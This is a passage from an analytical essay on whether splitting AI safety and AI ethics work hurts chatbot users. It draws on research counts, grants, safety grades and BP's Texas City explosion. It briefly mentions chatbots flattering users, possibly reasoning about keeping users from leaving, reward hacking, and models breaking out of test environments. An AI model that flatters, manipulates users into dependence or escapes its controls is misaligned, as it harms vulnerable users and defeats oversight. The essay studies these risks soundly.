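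A more serious limitation is that participants can rate both kinds of risk ten out of ten, so the ratings don't reflect the trade-off a foundation faces when it divides a limited budget between them.

Grants from 2023 don't show much sign of distraction either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League a grant worth about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, it gave the League a new grant worth about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" also increased that year. Britain's AI safety summit fits the critics' account better, because three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects closely related to extinction and only one dealt with democracy and rights.

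But ChatGPT had made almost everyone more interested in AI, so ethics organisations might have done even better if nobody had mentioned extinction. Ford was also unlikely to fund alignment research, so we can learn little from its grants about donors who were choosing between ethics and alignment.

Attention to one kind of harm may even help people who work on the other. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, and that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to influence public opinion, so they had a practical interest in finding effective messages. If they are right, someone who mainly fears extinction has a good reason to talk about the harms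 of companion chatbots.

None of this evidence covers budgets inside AI companies, which probably matter more to chatbot users than public opinion does. Companies have limited engineers and computing power, and often only a few weeks before a launch. They don't publish how they divide these resources between tests on weapons and tests on self-harm. In the best-known cases, such as Superalignment at OpenAI and the ethics and society team at Microsoft, safety teams seem to have lost out to products rather than to other safety teams. There is no sign that the savings went to the other kind of safety work.

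### Problems that nobody owns

Published research gives a rough idea of which problems go unattended. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 of these as safety or reliability research, using keywords and then a language model. They also searched the papers for words connected with eight high-risk subjects, such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each got credit for its share.

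Their best-known finding is that only 4% of company papers dealt with any of these subjects, compared with 6% of university papers. It would be easy to read this as 4% of the companies' safety research. In fact it is 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers on generative AI of every kind, including those on making models more capable. Strauss and colleagues also report what share of the papers on each subject counts as safety research. Those shares imply that about 114 of the 693 safety papers from companies and universities together, or one in six, dealt with a high-risk subject. (The 693 is lower than 1,178 because it counts only these institutions' shares of each paper.)

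The table converts their counts into rates, so that companies and universities are easier to compare.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and coding errors | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Medicine | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Misinformation | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Behaviour, including persuasion and sycophancy | 3.9 | 4.5 |
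| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Companies published much less than universities about medicine and misinformation, but twice as much about errors, which customers notice. Companies published only six papers on behaviour, and universities only 16. Strauss and colleagues found none on addiction or on relationships with chatbots.

That last finding depends heavily on the search terms. The terms for behaviour were variants of "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasion" and "reward-hacking", so the search would miss a study of loneliness that used none of those words. OpenAI and MIT released their study of users' emotional wellbeing in March 2025, the last month covered, but the count doesn't seem to include it. Reward hacking is mostly a technical problem, so some of the six company papers may have nothing to do with users. Strauss and colleagues also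 left out system cards, where companies publish many of their results on suicide and self-harm.

Their figures therefore measure public research, not how much work companies do. The gap between the two is probably largest for trust and safety. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although these companies moderate and filter every day. A small developer who wants to protect distressed users can't learn from work that larger companies don't share.

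A gap in research is not enough to show that dividing the work caused it. The case for blaming the division is strongest when one group had something that another needed, as with Allan Brooks's complaint, which seems never to have reached the researchers whose classifiers could have helped explain it. But merging departments would not have helped where information was lost within a single group, as it was between OpenAI's first warning about its agents in May 2026 and the attack in July.

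### Do the two groups repeat each other's research?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who ignore a neighbouring field may rediscover ideas already known there. They identify seven kinds of risk that both AI safety and AI ethics study. One is that a system will face conditions that differ from the data it learned from. Suppose a hospital uses software trained on patients from another city. A safety researcher would typically ask whether its predictions are still accurate, and an ethics researcher whether it has become less accurate for one group of patients. The hospital needs both answers, so little of this work is wasted even though the topics overlap.

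Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh worked from titles and abstracts, which can't show how often two teams did the same study. A better test would be to look for pairs of papers that apply the same method to the same question without citing each other. Some of that repetition would still be useful, because a result is more believable when an independent team also gets it.

The clearest example of duplication in this history was between companies. OpenAI was developing its own sycophancy test when Anthropic's researchers had already published one.

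Researchers probably lose more by failing to borrow each other's methods than by repeating studies. Safety researchers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no ethics papers that did this. The technique might reveal whether a companion chatbot's reasoning includes ways to stop a user from leaving. A company could also borrow the participatory methods of AI ethics and ask former heavy users to help write its tests for emotional reliance.

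### What specialisation saves

Judging whether instructions for growing a virus would work takes different expertise from deciding how a chatbot should answer a suicidal teenager. Virologists and psychiatrists both need years of training and colleagues who can spot their mistakes. A company that spread its few biologists across general safety teams would lose some of that checking. A small, separate team can also keep dangerous test results secret more easily.

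The two kinds of work need different standards of evidence, and someone who applied one standard to both would probably neglect one of them. A company that waited for victims before acting on bioweapons would act too late. Staff who work on emotional reliance could never change anything if they first had to show that a single incident could kill thousands of people. But people can use the stricter standard to delay things they don't want to do, as may have happened with ChatGPT's break reminders.

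Specialisation can also protect slow work from emergencies. A team responsible for everything will tend to spend its time on whatever is in the news. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI was facing lawsuits over suicides and telling staff to increase the number of daily users. A team handling all of that would have struggled to find time for the risks of models that didn't exist yet. After the attack on Hugging Face the following July, the same team would have been under pressure to work on catastrophic risk, and work on teenagers' safety might have had to wait.

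But separation alone doesn't protect a team, as the end of Superalignment showed. The team also needs resources that others can't take and a say in launches.

### Two kinds of safety at an oil refinery

Oil companies divide their safety work in a similar way. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually injure one worker at a time. Process safety covers leaks, fires and explosions, which can kill many workers at once and endanger people living nearby.

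On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a distillation tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. Faulty instruments hid the rising level, and the tower overflowed. Fuel shot out of a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling truck's engine probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Everyone who died was in or near temporary offices that BP had put close to the stack. Accidents at the refinery had killed 23 people in the previous 30 years.

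BP formed a panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had improved personal safety and had taken its falling injury rate as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of explosions. Many BP employees worked on process safety, but no senior leader in refining was dedicated to it. Staff combined figures from different refineries as reports moved up the company, which made problems at any one refinery harder to see.

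There had been plenty of warnings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes eight earlier incidents involving the same vent system, only two of which BP investigated as safety incidents. In more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of its gauge, and operators had not reported this. The federal agency for workplace safety also gave less attention to rare disasters, because it concentrated on sites with high injury rates.

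The imbalance is partly reversed in AI companies. BP measured and rewarded the prevention of frequent, small accidents, whereas frontier safety frameworks set thresholds for rare, enormous ones. But AI companies can make the same mistake of treating a good result on one kind of safety as reassurance about the other. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, did well on OpenAI's safety tests. It would be equally wrong to infer from a chatbot's good replies to suicidal users that it won't break out of a test environment.

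Baker's panel wanted stronger process-safety leadership, separate measures of process safety, and an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for at least five years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board wanted a new board member with expertise in process safety. Neither recommended merging the two kinds of safety. Specialists would remain specialists, and the people running the company would see both sets of results. The panel also warned that BP's head office had sent its refineries so many well-meant programmes that this "initiative overload" may have made process safety worse. An AI company could cause the same problem by asking every team to deal with every possible harm.

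One weakness of the comparison is that engineers understand how refineries explode and can count early signs of danger, such as overdue inspections. Nobody has equally reliable early signs that a model will escape human control or that a user will become delusional.

BP did not fully learn the lesson either. Five years after the Texas City explosion, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people. EHS Today's *Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored* reports that investigators again found that BP and the rig's operator had focused on injury rates. One investigator described an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City.

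### Attempts to join the work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, researchers refuse to discuss their differences, often by saying that they just do technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, the two sides avoid conflict by leaving the hard questions alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer the fourth, critical bridging, in which people set out exactly where they disagree and then work together where they can. For example, researchers from both fields might attack a model together or design an evaluation that both would accept.

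Critical bridging is sensible advice, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately leave out funding, lobbying and how communities work, which they say may drive the worst confrontations. They also admit that compromise can give a company an appearance of ethics or safety that it hasn't earned. They aim their proposal at researchers and policymakers, and there is no evidence that it has changed a company's decision to release a model.

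Researchers working on "socioaffective alignment" are trying to join the two kinds of work at the level of theory. Hannah Rose Kirk, the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel and three colleagues set out the idea in *Why human–AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025). They point out that a long relationship with a chatbot can change what a user wants. Suppose a lonely man asks his chatbot for company every night. The chatbot always does as he asks, but its company helps to change his wishes, and after six months he no longer wants to see his friends.

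The idea makes emotional reliance a central alignment problem instead of a side effect. But it is hard to turn into a test, because someone has to decide whether the man's wishes in January count for more than his wishes in July. No developer has publicly credited the idea with changing a release.

In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's earlier work on sycophancy, and his colleagues at the company published a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that the chatbot might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, which they called "disempowerment". Catastrophic-risk researchers often worry about humanity losing control of its future, and disempowerment is a similar loss in individual lives. Severe cases turned up in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, but were more common when people discussed relationships. Users tended to rate the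 worrying conversations more highly than others, which is another reason to distrust user ratings.

The study measured the potential for harm, since a transcript doesn't show what a user did next. It also covered models already on sale. Anthropic could use the results to train later models, but it hasn't reported holding one back from release because of them.

OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance have the best chance of affecting a release, because staff can see the results before launch. But the company has not published a score that would block a release, or reported delaying one because of a bad result. Companies might also fix a model after a bad score without disclosing it.

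A test can also improve a launch without blocking it. The line about self-harm that Anthropic added to the Mythos 5.1 system prompt came from policy specialists doing their ordinary job. It is better evidence of influence than anything known about the other attempts.

### Are companies good at one kind of safety and bad at the other?

If the two kinds of safety work competed for the same resources, companies that did well on one should tend to do badly on the other. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, in which outside experts grade AI companies, allows a rough check. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies scored in the D range. The same three led on current harms. No company got better than a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling far more capable AI.

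These grades suggest that some companies are more careful or better resourced than others, and that this affects both kinds of safety. They are also evidence against the idea that companies have solved the catastrophic problems and neglected only their users.

The grades can't settle the question, partly because companies can earn higher grades by publishing more. The current-harms category includes issues such as privacy and resistance to attacks, so a company could score fairly well in it even if its chatbot encouraged dependence. The institute also organised the 2023 pause letter, and critics of that letter might design the categories differently.

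### Jurisdiction, money or values?

Outside companies, sincere disagreement about AI probably explains a lot about who studies what, since someone who thinks extinction is likely has an obvious reason to work on alignment. But it's a poor explanation for failures inside OpenAI. If the Raines are right that nobody acted on their son's flagged messages, no plausible difference in values would explain it. People such as Steven Adler and Andrea Vallone also moved between the two kinds of work, apparently without having to change their beliefs. Nobody seems to have tested this properly by comparing people who share values and forecasts but not training.

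If companies avoid some problems for commercial reasons, universities should study them. Strauss and colleagues found this pattern for medicine and misinformation. For persuasion and sycophancy, the two groups' rates were 3.9 and 4.5 papers per 1,000, too close to count as a real difference given how few papers there were. University researchers may have neglected the subject partly because they can't see companies' chat records, but they didn't need those records to test a model for sycophancy. So commercial pressure can't be the whole reason so few people studied these problems early on.

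It better explains what companies did once they knew about a problem. OpenAI, for example, went back to a version of GPT-4o that was still too sycophantic, and later set a target for daily users.

The jurisdiction theory best explains the period before a problem becomes a scandal, when the people at OpenAI who worried about flattery could only give advice. Its account of status is weaker, because OpenAI's advertised salaries don't consistently favour the more abstract work. It also doesn't easily explain why a vacancy lasts after executives know about it. They could quickly appoint someone to own emotional reliance, so if they still haven't, the most likely reason is that they don't want to give that person power over a launch.

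Texas City also shows how the two causes can work together. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BP had set budget-cut targets of 25% in 1999 and another 25% in 2005, while much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. Baker's panel did not find enough evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to cut costs. Both findings could be right, because a low injury rate would have made the cuts look safe to executives who cared about safety. User ratings may have played the same role at OpenAI.

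Dividing the research does more good than harm. The evidence that it causes distraction or duplicated work is weak, and the benefits of expertise are large. The division does most of its damage at release, where there are thresholds for catastrophic risk but mostly advisers for harm to users. A company could correct this without merging teams by making a senior person responsible for harm to users and giving them the power to delay a launch.

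That would also help to distinguish the two main explanations, the lack of an owner and commercial pressure. The main problem was probably the lack of an owner if such a person delayed a popular model and the executives accepted the delay, and commercial pressure if the executives overruled the decision or quietly loosened the test.
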